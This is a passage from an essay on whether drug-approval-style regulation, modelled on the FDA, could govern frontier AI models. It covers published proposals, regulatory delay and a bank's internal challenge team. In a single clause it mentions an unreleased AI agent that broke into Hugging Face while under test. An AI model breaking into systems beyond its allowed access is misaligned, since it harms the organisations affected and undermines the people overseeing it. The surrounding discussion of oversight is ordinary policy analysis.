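In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether this would work for the most advanced models. They conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would fit badly, for four main reasons. The product is hard to define, nobody knows enough about some of the harms to put a probability on them, the risks may spread beyond the people who use the product, and many companies share the work of developing and deploying it. They don't reject approval altogether, and suggest that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

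The first difficulty is the one the bank had with its open chat assistant. A drug regulator approves a particular compound for particular patients at a particular dose. A regulator would not know which questions to ask if it approved a general-purpose model for every use at once, and it would never finish if it approved each use separately. An approval scheme might still manage a narrower task, such as deciding whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons are good enough for a model to be released. Approval therefore suits a short list of catastrophic harms better than the ordinary mistakes that concern the bank.

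In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, drew more hopeful lessons from the FDA. It emphasised the FDA's power to control entry to the market and the knowledge that drug regulation produces. Companies run trials because they can't sell a drug without them, and doctors and other researchers learn from the results how drugs work. AI developers keep much of the evidence about their models private, so a regulator that made them produce and share more of it would be useful even if it rarely refused approval.

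But a gate at the point of sale would also miss risks from unreleased models. A drug company earns very little from a compound that stays in the laboratory, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face was still under test. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, also from 2024, proposes two gates for the largest projects, one before large-scale training and another before deployment. Salvador acknowledges several practical problems, including how to define when a model is ready for deployment and how to run reliable experiments on it. The first gate is especially difficult because the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

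The common objection to approval is that it would be slow. PathAI was discussing its plans for AIM-NASH with the EMA in 2021 and received a favourable opinion in 2025. A developer that replaces its model every few months could not wait four years for each version, and delay also harms people the model would have helped. Change control plans could partly solve this by letting a regulator approve the tests and limits once, after which a developer could release any version that passes the tests and stays within the limits. The regulator would have to revise the tests regularly, because developers would learn to pass them and new models might have abilities that the tests don't cover.

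A weak regulator could also make matters worse. Westover's worry about safety cases applies too, because an approval that reviewers gave under pressure would reassure people who ought to be worried. The FDA can usually fall back on a trial that compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, but a regulator of frontier AI would have no equally convincing test for a rare catastrophe.

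### The method or the institution?

The FDA normally uses its method and its powers together, so it is hard to measure how much each contributes. A few cases in medicines separate the two to some extent.

The engineers who simulated the wear of an artificial knee didn't need a regulator's permission, but they used the method anyway and concluded that their evidence supported only low- to medium-risk uses. The method can therefore restrain people who are trying to be honest. It gives them a reason to write down the intended use, set the criteria before testing and notice when the evidence supports less than they had hoped.

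AIM-NASH is closer to the opposite case. The reviewers did not use the grid, but they had expertise, access to the data and the power to refuse, and they got better evidence and a more precise context of use from PathAI.

These are only two cases, and both involved competent people, but they suggest that the method mainly improves an honest assessment, while the institution makes a company do the assessment properly when it would prefer not to. The institution probably matters more where a mistake, such as a wrongful freeze, would seriously harm customers but barely affect the company, because the company is then most tempted to give a low rating.

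The bank can reproduce part of a regulator's role by giving the second team, which argues against its safety case, the authority to block a launch. The team should report to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the product, and the bank should record the reasons whenever an executive overrules the team, so that examiners can read them. This check would still be weaker than a regulator's, because the same board employs both teams. A provider whose model serves hundreds of banks can do more harm than any one of them, so it has even more need of a reviewer it can't overrule.
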